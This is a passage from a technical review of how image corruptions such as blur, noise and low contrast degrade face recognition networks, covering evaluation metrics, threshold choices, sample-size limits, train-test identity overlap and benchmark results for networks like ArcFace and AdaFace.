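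Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) tested one-sided corruption at a fixed threshold in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*. They degraded computer-generated probe faces and used ArcFace to compare each with a gallery of 167 clean ones. False non-matches rose as quality fell, most of all with blur and low resolution. False matches were most common near the original quality and became rarer with most kinds of damage, as the toy model predicts. Low contrast and high brightness were exceptions and could produce many false matches. In their discussion section, they say that both error rates increase, which contradicts their own curves. Each genuine pair appears to be a generated face and its own degraded copy, which is an easier test than two separate photographs.

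*Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) provides a clearer counterexample. Neither ArcFace nor AdaFace returned a wrong person for the original probes or for probes reduced to 37 × 37 pixels. When the probes combined sunglasses with blur or low resolution, the rate of wrong identifications rose sharply. The toy model rules this out by assuming that the shared direction is perpendicular to every clean face. In a real gallery, a few faces may lie closer to that direction than the rest, making damaged probes more likely to match them. A search compares each probe with many faces, and one wrong match above the threshold is enough for an error.

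The model also uses the same u for every corruption, which would make severity matter more than type. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) compares blur with reduced resolution and reports that type matters far less than severity. However, the study's moderate settings were chosen to have roughly equal effects on recognition, which weakens this support for the model.

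Deng, Xiong and colleagues offer more direct evidence for a shared direction. They subtracted the part of each embedding that points towards the cluster centre and rescaled the rest. In the toy model, this would recover the clean embedding perfectly. In their test on sets of images, it cut the false non-match rate from 11.4% to 6.4% at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. So some of the error comes from a component that all damaged faces share, and much of the rest may come from information lost from the images.

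### Why would different kinds of damage push the same way?

One explanation is that the signal from the image shrinks inside the network, leaving mostly a constant. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and adds a constant, the bias. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the product of weights and input became smaller in the later layers as images became noisier or more rotated, because unfamiliar inputs fit the patterns in the weights less well. The biases stay the same size. Across eight datasets of images and text, the networks' outputs drifted towards a constant close to the best guess possible without seeing the input.

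This mechanism would produce the toy model. Suppose the part of a vector that depends on the face has length 10 and the constant part, at right angles to it, has length 2. After normalisation, the vector points almost entirely along the face part. If corruption shrinks the face part to length 1, the constant part is now twice as long as the face part, which corresponds to a = 2/3 in the toy model.

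The cluster that Deng, Xiong and colleagues describe could be connected to the known collapse of embeddings of poor images towards the origin. They regard the two as unrelated because their embeddings all have length 1, but normalisation removes only the length, and a vector that shrinks towards a small constant still ends up pointing in that constant's direction. The collapse is well documented, though in classifiers and regression networks rather than siamese ones, and Kang, Setlur and colleagues found exceptions such as adversarial inputs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds that regression networks without normalisation layers or bounded outputs can diverge instead of settling on a constant. A direct test on a face network would compare the cluster's centre with the embedding that the biases alone produce.

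Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain the cluster by how training moves images. In a network with random weights, all images start near one point. Training then moves the training images away from that point, along with images that affect the weights in similar ways, and leaves unfamiliar images near it. In a network trained on faces, the images closest to the point were mostly not faces, poor-quality faces were further out, and good ones were furthest. Deng, Xiong and colleagues, who cite this work, found that the centre of their cluster appeared early but shifted considerably during training. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, in which damaged faces stay where they began, but they may still move together because training affects them all in a similar way.

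Normalisation layers are another possible cause. Batch normalisation, a common type, rescales signals using averages and variances recorded from the training images. If those images were clean, the recorded values don't match the signals from noisy images, and every image with the same noise gets a similar error. This could plausibly cause the cluster, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Noise and blur change the signals in different ways, so the mismatch should produce a separate cluster for each type of corruption, not a single shared one.

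The remaining explanation is that corruption removes fine detail the network needs to identify a person. Blur removes high spatial frequencies, the rapid changes in brightness that make up edges and skin texture. In *FaceMoE* (2026), mild blur (σ = 1) barely changed accuracy on LFW, from 99.75% to 99.71%, but blur with σ = 5 reduced it to 76.53%, which the paper attributes to the loss of identity cues. JPEG compression at quality 30, which also discards fine detail, reduced accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points. The network therefore seems not to need the finest detail, and the damage probably begins when blur removes coarser features. This evidence is indirect, since strong blur removes many frequencies at once. Lost detail would explain why an embedding moves away from the same person's other embeddings, but not why it moves toward those of faces obscured by a hand or a shadow.

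### Does the length of an embedding reveal the damage?

Many face networks produce embeddings of varying length and rescale them to length 1 before comparing them. If damaged images have shorter embeddings, the original length, or norm, indicates image quality without extra computation. *On measuring the iconicity of a face* (2019) found that the norm separated levels of blur "quite well", and *Local and Global Feature Attention Fusion Network for Face Recognition* (2024) reports a high correlation between the norm and the strength of motion blur. MagFace, a training method described in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), encourages longer embeddings for better images.

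*AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) uses the embedding norm during training to set how much weight difficult images get. Kim, Jain and Liu justify this with a correlation of 0.52 between the norm and an automatic quality score on 1,534 images, which means the norm accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the score. The images also came from the training data, with some artificial degradation added.

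More recent work suggests that an embedding's norm is not always a reliable guide to image quality. According to *FunFace* (2026), the norm rises with an image's usefulness for recognition among poor images, but falls with it among better ones. *Learning to Attract and Repel* (2026) reports, citing earlier research, that motion blur, occlusion and lighting can inflate the norm, making an unidentifiable face appear to be of good quality.

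In *AFID* (2026), a fingerprint network trained with MagFace's method gave blank surfaces and cluttered backgrounds norms as high as those of good prints. Its training had included no such images, so it had not learned to give them short embeddings. The fading that Kang, Setlur and colleagues describe therefore does not always happen. Adding a training term that pulled the norms of images without ridges towards a low target fixed the failure and left the norms of real prints almost unchanged.

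## Which metrics reveal the degradation, and which hide it?

A test gives every pair of images a similarity score, and a metric reduces all those scores to one number. Depending on the metric, the same scores can make a corruption look harmless or disastrous. The two basic error rates depend on the decision threshold t:

- false match rate, FMR(t): the share of impostor pairs that score t or higher;
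- false non-match rate, FNMR(t): the share of genuine pairs that score below t.

Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. The other common metrics for verification deal with this trade-off in different ways:

- Accuracy is the share of all pairs that the network judges correctly. With equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, as in LFW, it equals 1 − (FMR + FNMR)/2. A study can compute it at a fixed threshold, set on clean pairs, or at a refitted one, chosen again on the corrupted pairs.
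- FNMR at a fixed FMR is the false non-match rate at the threshold where the FMR equals a target, such as 0.1%. Some papers, including *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), also report its complement, the true match rate.
- The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are equal.
- The area under the ROC curve (AUC) uses every threshold at once. The ROC curve plots the true match rate against the FMR, and the area under it is the probability that a random genuine pair scores higher than a random impostor pair. A perfect network has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

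Standards for deployed systems specify an operating point. *Position* (Marshalkin, 2026), a paper on age estimation, lists several such standards. US federal guidelines on digital identity require an FMR of at most 0.01% and recommend an FNMR below 5%. The EU's border system requires an FMR of 0.05% with an FNMR below 1%.

### One set of scores, seven results

An example with invented scores shows how far the metrics can diverge. Suppose genuine and impostor scores are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and there are equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs. On clean images, the genuine mean is 0.6 and the impostor mean is 0. A threshold of 0.309 is 3.09 standard deviations above the impostor mean, which gives an FMR of 0.1%, and 2.91 standard deviations below the genuine mean, which gives an FNMR of 0.2%.

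One-sided corruption then lowers the genuine mean to 0.35 and leaves the impostor mean at 0. Two-sided corruption moves the genuine mean to 0.45 and the impostor mean to 0.25. Impostor scores also rise in the toy model.

| Metric | Clean | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, refitted threshold | 99.9% | 96.0% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy, fixed threshold | 99.9% | 82.9% | 82.2% |
| FMR, fixed threshold | 0.1% | 0.1% | 28% |
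| FNMR, fixed threshold | 0.2% | 34% | 7.9% |
| FNMR, threshold refitted to an FMR of 0.1% | 0.2% | 34% | 86% |
| Equal error rate | 0.1% | 4.0% | 16% |
| AUC | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.921 |

In the one-sided case, a passport gate that kept its threshold of 0.309 would turn away 34% of genuine travellers. Refitted accuracy makes the damage look tolerable, because it falls only from 99.9% to 96.0% at the best new threshold of 0.175, halfway between the two means. Refitting avoids most of the rejections by letting the FMR rise from 0.1% to 4.0%, forty times the rate the operator chose.

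In the two-sided case, the FNMR at the fixed threshold is only 7.9%, so this corruption would seem the milder one if a study reported nothing else. But the system would now accept 28% of impostors at the same threshold. Accuracy at that threshold doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because it is about 82–83% in both. More than three quarters of the errors in the two-sided case are false matches, while nearly all the errors in the other case are false non-matches.

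"FNMR at an FMR of 0.1%" is also ambiguous unless the study specifies which impostor pairs set the threshold. With one-sided corruption, the choice makes no difference here because the impostor scores didn't change. With two-sided corruption, the FNMR is 7.9% if the threshold comes from clean impostor pairs and 86% if it comes from corrupted ones.

The EER, the AUC and refitted accuracy depend only on the relative order of the genuine and impostor scores. If a corruption lowered every score in the example by 0.2, none of these metrics would change, but the FNMR at the fixed threshold would rise from 0.2% to 18%. The AUC is also insensitive to failures at strict operating points. The region with an FMR below 0.1% takes up a thousandth of the width of the ROC plot, so if a network failed completely there, its AUC would fall by at most 0.001.

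### Fixed and refitted thresholds on real faces

*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* measured the gap between fixed and refitted thresholds with ten separately trained copies of AdaFace. The task was to decide from the highest score in a search whether the person in a probe was in the gallery at all. Accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for people who were in the gallery and one for people who were not. The fixed threshold of 0.495 came from original mugshots and a gallery with two images of each of 12,926 people. These are the results for that gallery:

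| Probe | Refitted threshold | Accuracy, refitted | Accuracy, fixed | Success rate for people in the gallery, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.495 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Blurred, σ = 4 | 0.368 | 91.1% | 66.5% | 33.0% |
| Reduced to 14 × 14 pixels | 0.322 | 64.8% | 50.4% | 0.9% |

For both kinds of damaged probe, the fixed threshold correctly rejected essentially everyone who was not in the gallery. An accuracy of 50.4% therefore means that the system found almost nobody who was in the gallery. This resembles the one-sided case in the example, where only the probes are damaged, genuine scores fall, and false matches stay rare.

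A threshold can also be refitted to different criteria. The study used the threshold that balanced the two kinds of error, which gave an accuracy of 62.8% with one gallery image per person and 14 × 14 probes. Maximising accuracy instead would have raised it to 65.1% but lowered the success rate for people in the gallery from 63.2% to 47.6%.

Refitting the threshold requires labels for the corrupted images, which a deployed system doesn't have, but it helps show whether the embeddings still separate different people. If accuracy stays high with the refitted threshold but falls sharply with the fixed one, the scores have mainly shifted. If both accuracies fall sharply, the genuine and impostor scores overlap and no threshold can separate them well.

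*A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026) measured the FNMR for the authorised operator on selected still photographs and on the drone's own video. At a threshold of 0.18, it rose from 0.32% on the photographs to 7.3% on the video. At the stricter threshold used in deployment, 0.55, it was 35.1%. The ratio between the first two figures is uncertain because there were only 76 still photographs of the operator, each making up 1.3% of the set.

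Even without a change of threshold, a system with a low EER can have a much higher FNMR at a strict operating point. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, faces compressed to 1,024 bytes with JPEG-AI, a neural-network codec, had an EER of 0.09%. Their FNMR at an FMR of 0.01% was 1.00%, about eleven times as high, although this figure averages two face networks and the EER comes from one.

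The same benchmark tested whether ordinary image-quality measures could replace verification errors as a metric. At 1,024 bytes, PSNR, which measures pixel error, correlated with the EER at only −0.45 across twelve codecs. Leaving out two neural codecs with incomplete results strengthened the correlation to −0.82, and at 512 bytes all the quality measures predicted the EER. Image quality can therefore be a rough guide when the damage is severe, but a poor basis for choosing between codecs that all work fairly well.

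### Ranked search

A search sorts the gallery by similarity to the probe, so its usual metrics need no threshold. Rank-1 is the share of probes whose top result shows the right person, and Rank-k is the share with a correct image among the first k.

Mean average precision (mAP) takes all the correct images into account. Each correct image in the ranked list contributes a fraction, which is the number of correct images found so far divided by that image's rank. The average of these fractions is the probe's average precision, and mAP is the mean over all probes.

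Mean inverse negative penalty (mINP) depends on the correct image that comes last. Chen and colleagues define it for n probes as

mINP = (1/n) · Σ |Gᵢ| / Rᵢ,

where |Gᵢ| is the number of correct gallery images for probe i and Rᵢ is the rank of the last one. For a single probe with three correct images, the metrics compare as follows:

| Ranks of the correct images | Top image correct? | Average precision | Inverse negative penalty |
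|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2, 10 | yes | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| 1, 2, 1,000 | yes | 0.67 | 0.003 |
| 2, 3, 4 | no | 0.64 | 0.75 |

When the third image falls from rank 10 to rank 1,000, Rank-1 does not change, average precision barely changes, and the inverse negative penalty falls a hundredfold. Chen and colleagues consider mINP an appropriate indicator of robustness to corruption, and it collapses in their tests on damaged pedestrian images. It is less informative about a wrong image at the top of the list, as the last row shows. One unreadable gallery image can also ruin a probe's score even if the other images are easy to find.

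Lowering every score by the same amount leaves all these metrics unchanged, since the order stays the same. They also apply only when the gallery contains the right person. When it doesn't, the search still ranks somebody first, and we again need a threshold or some other test to decide whether to accept the result.

### Corruption error and the level of chance

Benchmarks with many corruptions usually combine the results into one number. For a corruption c, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a classifier's error rates E over the five severity levels and divide by the corresponding sum for AlexNet, an older classifier, whose error rates are written here as A:

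CE(c) = (E₁ + … + E₅) / (A₁ + … + A₅).

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A value of 77%, roughly that of the classifier ResNet-50, means that errors run at about 77% of AlexNet's level. A second version subtracts the errors on clean images, so that it measures the decline:

Relative CE(c) = Σ(Eₛ − E_clean) / Σ(Aₛ − A_clean).

Suppose corruption raises a newer network's error rate from 24% to 60% and AlexNet's from 44% to 78%, the same at every severity. The newer network's corruption error is 60/78, or 77%, but its relative corruption error is 36/34, or 106%. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images but loses slightly more accuracy when images are corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich found this kind of difference between AlexNet and later classifiers.

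The second formula can fail for face verification, where good networks lose almost no accuracy under mild corruptions. Kang and colleagues found that the network ElasticFace was 99.80% accurate both on clean faces and on faces with shifted colours. If ElasticFace were the baseline, the denominator for that corruption would be zero.

Kang and colleagues use a different formula with a similar name. Their relative corruption error is the share of clean accuracy that the network loses:

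RCE = (accuracy on clean pairs − accuracy on corrupted pairs) / accuracy on clean pairs.

Relative corruption error understates the degradation because it divides the drop in accuracy by clean accuracy and ignores chance. Half the pairs are genuine, so guessing would score 50%. ShuffleNet, a small network, fell from 99.43% accuracy on clean pairs to 59.54% with salt-and-pepper noise, averaged over the five severity levels. Its relative corruption error is 39.89/99.43, or 40%, but it lost 39.89 of its 49.43 points above chance, or about 81%. Even if it had been reduced to guessing, its relative corruption error would be only about 50%.

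In verification, where chance is 50%, correcting for chance roughly doubles the relative corruption error of any network with nearly perfect clean accuracy. The correction matters most when comparing tasks. In a classification test with 1,000 equally common classes, chance is 0.1%, so a 40% loss of accuracy leaves a network much further above chance than the same loss would in verification.

### What happens to rejected images?

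Because the commercial services often found no face in a corrupted image, Kang and colleagues report three numbers for them: the rejection rate r, the accuracy a on the accepted samples, and an overall accuracy, (1 − r)·a, that counts every rejection as an error. With Gaussian noise, Tencent's service was right on 95.9% of the samples it accepted, but it rejected 49% of all samples, so its overall accuracy was 49.1%.

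Accuracy on accepted samples overstates robustness because the faces the service could still find were probably the less damaged ones. It is also undefined if the service rejects every sample. This happened once, and the results table lists the accuracy as 0%, which lowers that service's average.

The overall accuracy is too harsh in a different way, because it counts a rejected impostor pair as a mistake. A gate that finds no face stays shut, which is the right outcome for an impostor. If "no face detected" counted as "different", like the "unsure" answers of Deng, Xiong and colleagues, the rejected genuine pairs would be false non-matches. The overall accuracy would then be about 73% if half the rejected samples were impostor pairs.

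A strict threshold can distort results in the same way as a rejection. In the AdaFace experiment with 14 × 14 probes, 100% of the search results that the fixed threshold accepted for people in the gallery were the right person, compared with 66% to 84% for refitted thresholds. The fixed threshold reached 100% by accepting less than 2% of these probes.

### Retained similarity

A study can also measure how much of a pair's similarity remains after corruption, without deciding whether the pair matches. Dhouib, Buscaldi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Leveraging Contrastive Learning for a Similarity-Guided Tampered Document Data Generation Pipeline*, for a network that compares small crops of document images. They collected about 50,000 pairs of text crops that scored above 0.9, altered one crop in each pair and compared it with its unaltered partner. They plotted the average percentage of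 similarity that remained as noise, blur, rotation, compression and other changes became stronger.

Most uses of retained similarity, including several described earlier, compare an image with its own corrupted copy. Dhouib and colleagues used near-identical partners instead, which makes the test slightly more realistic. They also wanted the similarity to fall, because their network selects text that will blend in when pasted into a document and must detect a mismatch in blur or brightness. They trained it to treat altered crops as dissimilar. For a face network, the same falling curves would be a sign of damage.

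Retained similarity is calculated only from genuine pairs, so it does not reflect changes in impostor scores. A network that gave every image the same embedding would be useless, yet it would retain 100% of its similarity under any corruption. In the invented scores above, one-sided corruption reduces the mean genuine score from 0.6 to 0.35, retaining 58%, and two-sided corruption reduces it to 0.45, retaining 75%. Yet the two-sided case has four times the EER, because the impostor scores have risen.

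An average can also hide the pairs that fail. If 90% of the similarity remains on average, every pair may have lost a little, or one pair in ten may have lost all of it. Only the second case would cause many false non-matches at a typical threshold.

In the face compression benchmark, retained similarity and error rates favored different codecs. On faces 112 pixels wide, the benchmark's own codec preserved more similarity to the original than JPEG-AI did, with a median cosine of 0.948 against 0.930. But its FNMR at an FMR of 0.01% was slightly higher at 1,024 bytes, 1.26% against 1.00%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the safest reading is that the greater similarity did not measurably improve verification.

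### How many impostor pairs does a false match rate need?

Multiplying the number of impostor pairs by the false match rate (FMR) gives the expected number of false matches. LFW has 3,000 impostor pairs, so an FMR of 0.01% corresponds to 0.3 false matches. Marshalkin therefore uses 1% as the main operating point on LFW, where the estimate is based on 30 false matches. At an FMR of 0.1%, as in the worked example, it would be based on three.

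One rule of thumb requires at least 10 expected false matches, and another requires at least 30. With 10, the 95% uncertainty is about ±62% of the measured rate. In *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets*, Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) calculate that to measure an error rate to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence, the number of comparisons must be about 370 divided by the error rate. A false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% therefore requires 370,000 impostor comparisons. LFW's 3,000 would be enough only for an FMR above 12%.

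These calculations treat the pairs as independent, but pairs that share a person are not. Among m people with one image each, every person appears in m − 1 impostor pairs, so someone who resembles many others raises many scores at once. *Identities, Not Pairs* (Khazem, 2026) tested the consequences on photographs of products, birds, cars and other subjects, but not faces. Setting the threshold from the highest-scoring impostor pairs produced up to 2.87 times the intended FMR. A safety margin that assumed independent pairs should have worked in 95% of trials but failed in up to 55%.

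Khazem's own method, COVE, ranks the new pair among all pairs formed from the calibration images, the probe and the reference, and accepts it only if the pair ranks high enough. This guarantees the intended FMR on average if the probe and the reference come from the same conditions as the calibration images, so the guarantee doesn't cover a blurred probe compared with a sharp reference.

The November 2026 study *Contamination at the Operating Point* translates the rules of thumb into numbers of people. It counts each pair of people once, however many images they have:

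| Target FMR | Independent impostor pairs for 10 false matches | People for 10 false matches | People for 30 false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 100,000 | 448 | 776 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 1,415 | 2,450 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 million | 4,473 | 7,747 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 billion | 44,722 | 77,461 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, since different pairs of people can still share a person. The study estimated the effect for IJB-C, a widely used benchmark with 3,531 people and 15.6 million impostor comparisons. It repeatedly resampled the people, measured how much the FMR varied, and calculated how many independent comparisons would give the same variation. At an FMR of 1 in a million, it found the benchmark equivalent to 2.7 million independent comparisons. That yields fewer than three independent false matches, yet papers routinely report results at this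 FMR. The benchmark supports an FMR of 1 in 100,000 under the rule of ten and 1 in 10,000 under the rule of 30.

Corrupting the same pairs in many ways doesn't solve this problem, because the 300,000 impostor comparisons in the 100 corrupted versions of LFW all come from the same 3,000 pairs of faces. Severe corruption may also make the comparisons less independent. When the study searched a training set for people who also appear in IJB-C, 34.5% of the apparent matches were to images without a discernible face, although such images made up 3.3% of the set. A few blank or heavily blurred images resembled many different people, like the cluster of unrecognizable faces described earlier.

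### When the test contains people from the training set

A network can also appear better than it is when its training data includes people in the test. The same study used MS1MV3 (about 93,000 people) to test a network trained on WebFace42M (about two million people). An automatic search suggested that 88.6% of the people in MS1MV3 were also in the training set. Removing these people and duplicates left 10,102 people. The study used the same network throughout and set a separate threshold for each test group.

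| FMR | FNMR, all people | FNMR, after removal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 |

Removing the same number of people at random had almost no effect, so the smaller test set can't explain the increase. The last ratio is the least certain, with a 95% interval from 11.5 to 17.2.

The overlap matters in two ways. Genuine pairs of unfamiliar people are harder for the network, so more of them fall below any given threshold. Training has also pushed familiar people apart, which removes most of the very high impostor scores and makes a lenient threshold look safe. For an FMR of 1 in a million, the full test set gave a threshold of 0.339, while the unfamiliar people required 0.527. At 0.339, the FNMR for unfamiliar people was 4.72%, about 3.4 times the figure for the full set, and raising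 the threshold to 0.527 multiplied it by another 4.1.

Having the same people in the training and test sets barely changes ordinary accuracy. According to *Contamination at the Operating Point*, earlier research found that almost 47% of the people in LFW also appear in a common training set, and measured a bias of 0.04 to 1.01 percentage points in accuracy on LFW and similar benchmarks.

Because of the overlap, a fixed threshold in a corruption test may be too lenient for strangers even before noise or blur is added. The experiment used no artificial corruption, so it doesn't show whether the overlap makes the additional loss from corruption look larger or smaller.

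The choice of images can matter even more than the overlap. Another test used a different network and 150,000 people whom the search had not found in the training set. With four random images per person, the network had an FNMR of 18.5% at an FMR of 1 in a million. With the first four images in each person's folder, which tend to resemble each other more, the FNMR was 0.85%, or 22 times lower. A difference that large between uncorrupted photographs could easily hide the effect of a moderate blur unless the clean and corrupted tests use exactly the same images.

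## How much do face verification networks lose?

The accuracy a face verification network loses depends mainly on the type and strength of the corruption. After JPEG compression or a shift in colour, good networks still judge about 99% of the pairs in LFW correctly, but heavy noise or strong blur can reduce the same networks' accuracy almost to chance. The studies below compare clean and corrupted versions of the same pairs, so the drop can't come from using different photographs. They mostly report accuracy on equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, for which guessing gives 50%.

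### Four networks in 2017

Grm and colleagues ran an early systematic test on AlexNet, VGG-Face, GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet, which have between 3.8 million and 117 million learned weights. They trained all four from scratch on the same 1.8 million photographs, so differences in the results come from the networks' designs, not their training data. They then corrupted only the probe in each of LFW's 6,000 pairs. The accuracies they report use a threshold refitted for each of the ten groups into which LFW divides its pairs.

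Blur lowered accuracy quickly in all four networks, and strong noise also caused large losses. GoogLeNet lost the most accuracy from both, while VGG-Face was the most resistant to noise. Reduced contrast and JPEG compression mattered much less. Accuracy stayed well above 90% even with more than 60% of the contrast removed, and compression had little effect until the lowest quality setting. At that setting, accuracy was about the same as with a blur of σ = 5, which is plausible because the two leave a similar amount of detail. In the *FaceMoE* results described earlier, strong blur was also far more harmful than moderate JPEG compression.

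Brightening the probe also hurt all four networks by similar amounts. Grm and colleagues rank VGG-Face first at every brightness setting in their results section, but describe it as the weakest on brightness in their conclusion.

Blacking out the eyes together with the skin around them did the most harm, followed by blacking out the eyes alone, the nose and the mouth. VGG-Face was the most accurate network on intact photographs, but it fell behind SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet when the eyes or nose were missing. GoogLeNet was the weakest on blur and noise but varied least when parts of the face were missing, so robustness to one corruption was a poor predictor of robustness to another. Removing colour made almost no difference to any network except AlexNet, although all four had trained only on colour images.

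### Nineteen networks and twenty corruptions

Kang and colleagues tested newer networks and more corruptions. Their 19 open-source networks date from 2015 to 2024 and, unlike the four from 2017, don't share a training set. The table gives LFW accuracies for five of them. The average covers 20 corruptions at five severity levels each. The last column gives the corruption with the lowest average accuracy over its five levels.

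| Network | Clean | Average, corrupted | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.23% | 92.51% | 76.74% (salt-and-pepper noise) |
| ArcFace | 99.50% | 95.16% | 88.31% (defocus blur) |
| AdaFace | 99.83% | 95.20% | 86.70% (shot noise) |
| TopoFR | 99.78% | 92.49% | 70.70% (salt-and-pepper noise) |
| ShuffleNet | 99.43% | 88.84% | 59.54% (salt-and-pepper noise) |

(Shot noise imitates the random variation in the number of photons that reach a camera, which is most visible in dim light.)

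TopoFR (2024) makes less than a third as many errors as FaceNet (2015) on clean pairs, but both have an error rate of about 7.5% on corrupted pairs.

AdaFace has the highest average in the table, 95.20%, but it leads ArcFace by only 0.04 points. The appendix lists results by severity level, and these average 96.77% for AdaFace. For the other four networks, the table and appendix agree. If the appendix is right, AdaFace leads by 1.6 points and its worst corruption is salt-and-pepper noise, at 89.2%.

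Shifted colours, altered saturation, brightening, JPEG compression, zoom blur and pixelation did little harm, with every network staying above 94% accuracy on average. The saturation results also support the earlier finding about colour, because no network lost more than 0.7 points at level 2, which leaves only a tenth of the original saturation. Noise did the most damage, especially salt-and-pepper noise, which reduced accuracy to between 59.54% (ShuffleNet) and 88.90% (ArcFace).

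### The loss comes late

Averages over five levels make the decline look gentler than it is. These are the accuracies with Gaussian noise:

| Network | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 98.65% | 97.75% | 94.15% | 83.73% | 64.92% |
| ArcFace | 98.93% | 98.42% | 96.47% | 91.02% | 81.22% |
| AdaFace | 99.70% | 99.57% | 98.02% | 91.68% | 75.65% |
| TopoFR | 99.37% | 96.72% | 86.52% | 69.85% | 58.47% |
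| ShuffleNet | 97.67% | 93.03% | 80.45% | 60.47% | 52.02% |

At level 1, TopoFR loses less than half a percentage point of accuracy. Kang and colleagues write in their introduction that "light" Gaussian noise reduces its accuracy to 82.2%, but that figure is the average over all five noise levels, two of which are very strong.

The best network also depends on the level of noise. AdaFace leads this table up to level 4, but ArcFace is ahead by more than five points at level 5. A higher corruption level is not always harder. With snow, ArcFace scored 94.15% at level 4 and 95.62% at level 5.

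Kang and colleagues describe choosing the best threshold for each dataset, but only for the commercial services they tested. For the open-source networks, an accuracy near 50%, such as ShuffleNet's at level 5, could therefore mean either that the scores of same-person and different-person pairs overlap or only that the threshold no longer fits.

### Blur, contrast and fine detail

In tests by Kang and colleagues, defocus blur lowered accuracy to between 79.71% for SphereFace and 94.30% for FaceNet, and it was the most harmful of the 20 corruptions for ArcFace. These results agree with Grm and colleagues' findings on blur, but they contradict Kang and colleagues' own statement that most networks show "negligible degradation" under sensor corruptions such as defocus blur. The misreading probably comes from averaging by category, since the other two sensor corruptions, colour shift and pixelation,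 are nearly harmless.

Contrast seems to be a point of disagreement, because reducing it lowered the accuracy of some of the newer networks by more than 15 points on average. Most of that loss comes from the two strongest settings, which keep 10% and 5% of the original contrast. FaceNet was still 96.85% accurate at level 3, which keeps 20%, but fell to 78.67% at level 4 and 50.27% at level 5. With 5% of the contrast, an ordinary 8-bit image has only about 13 brightness steps left, so some detail is permanently lost. Enough remains to recognise a face, though, since AdaFace still scored 98.37%.

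Kang and colleagues attribute the damage from noise partly to the networks' reliance on high frequencies, or fine detail. The pixelation results complicate this explanation. The strongest pixelation replaces the face with blocks about four pixels wide and removes most fine detail, yet AdaFace scored 99.77% and TopoFR 95.48%. With the strongest Gaussian noise, they scored 75.65% and 58.47%. Removing fine detail therefore reduces accuracy much less than adding false detail does. A network can be sensitive to high-frequency noise without needing fine detail to identify a face.

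Covering part of the face produced a different ranking again. With ellipses covering a quarter of the image, AdaFace scored 97.07%, TopoFR 95.63% and ArcFace 88.70%, although ArcFace is far better than TopoFR with noise. The ellipses are placed at random, so many miss the eye region, which mattered most in the 2017 test.

### What predicts robustness?

Across the 19 networks Kang and colleagues tested, the correlation between clean accuracy and average corrupted accuracy on LFW is about 0.77, so their conclusion that robustness to corruption is unrelated to clean accuracy is too strong. Leaving out SphereFace and CosFace, the two least accurate networks on clean pairs, lowers the correlation to about 0.6. Clean accuracy is still a poor way to choose between good networks, as TopoFR and FaceNet illustrate. All but the two weakest networks score between 99.1% and 99.9% on clean pairs, a range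 too narrow to be much use in predicting how they will handle noise.

The loss function doesn't reliably predict robustness either. Kang and colleagues credit ArcFace's resistance to noise to its angular-margin loss. But ArcFace-IR, which they also tested, uses the same loss with a different architecture and scored only 74.51% with salt-and-pepper noise, 14 points below ArcFace. A third network, with ArcFace-IR's architecture and another margin loss, AM-Softmax, reached 82.50%. So architecture, training data or some detail of training must also matter, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

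A larger network isn't necessarily more robust. Trained with the same loss, MobileFace (1.2 million weights) averaged 91.50% on corrupted pairs, while ResNet50 (40.3 million) averaged 91.23%.

### Profile views and video frames

LFW is an easy dataset, and a corruption could do more harm to pairs that are already difficult. Kang and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on two other datasets. CFP-FP has 7,000 pairs, each with one frontal view and one profile. For YouTube Faces (YTF), they took the middle frame of each video and formed 5,000 pairs.

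| Network | CFP-FP, clean | CFP-FP, corrupted | YTF, clean | YTF, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 95.19% | 88.10% | 91.47% | 80.84% |
| ArcFace | 92.61% | 87.69% | 93.08% | 86.92% |
| AdaFace | 95.45% | 91.35% | 93.00% | 87.47% |
| TopoFR | 94.51% | 86.86% | 92.30% | 83.43% |
| ShuffleNet | 91.59% | 80.73% | 91.85% | 79.56% |

The average losses on CFP-FP are close to those on LFW. AdaFace loses 4.1 points and ShuffleNet 10.9, compared with 4.6 and 10.6 on LFW. The effects of a profile view and a corruption are therefore roughly additive on average. Blur is an exception. Defocus blur left no network above 81% on CFP-FP and replaced noise as AdaFace's worst corruption.

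The losses on YTF are larger for all five networks. Frames from web videos often have motion blur and compression already, so the added corruption may be damaging images that were poor to begin with. That would fit the steep declines at high corruption levels on LFW, but the study doesn't measure the quality of the original frames.

The ranking of the networks also changes with the dataset. FaceNet and TopoFR are level on LFW, but FaceNet leads by 1.2 points on CFP-FP and trails by 2.6 on YTF. A difference of one or two points on a single dataset is therefore weak evidence that one network is more robust than another.

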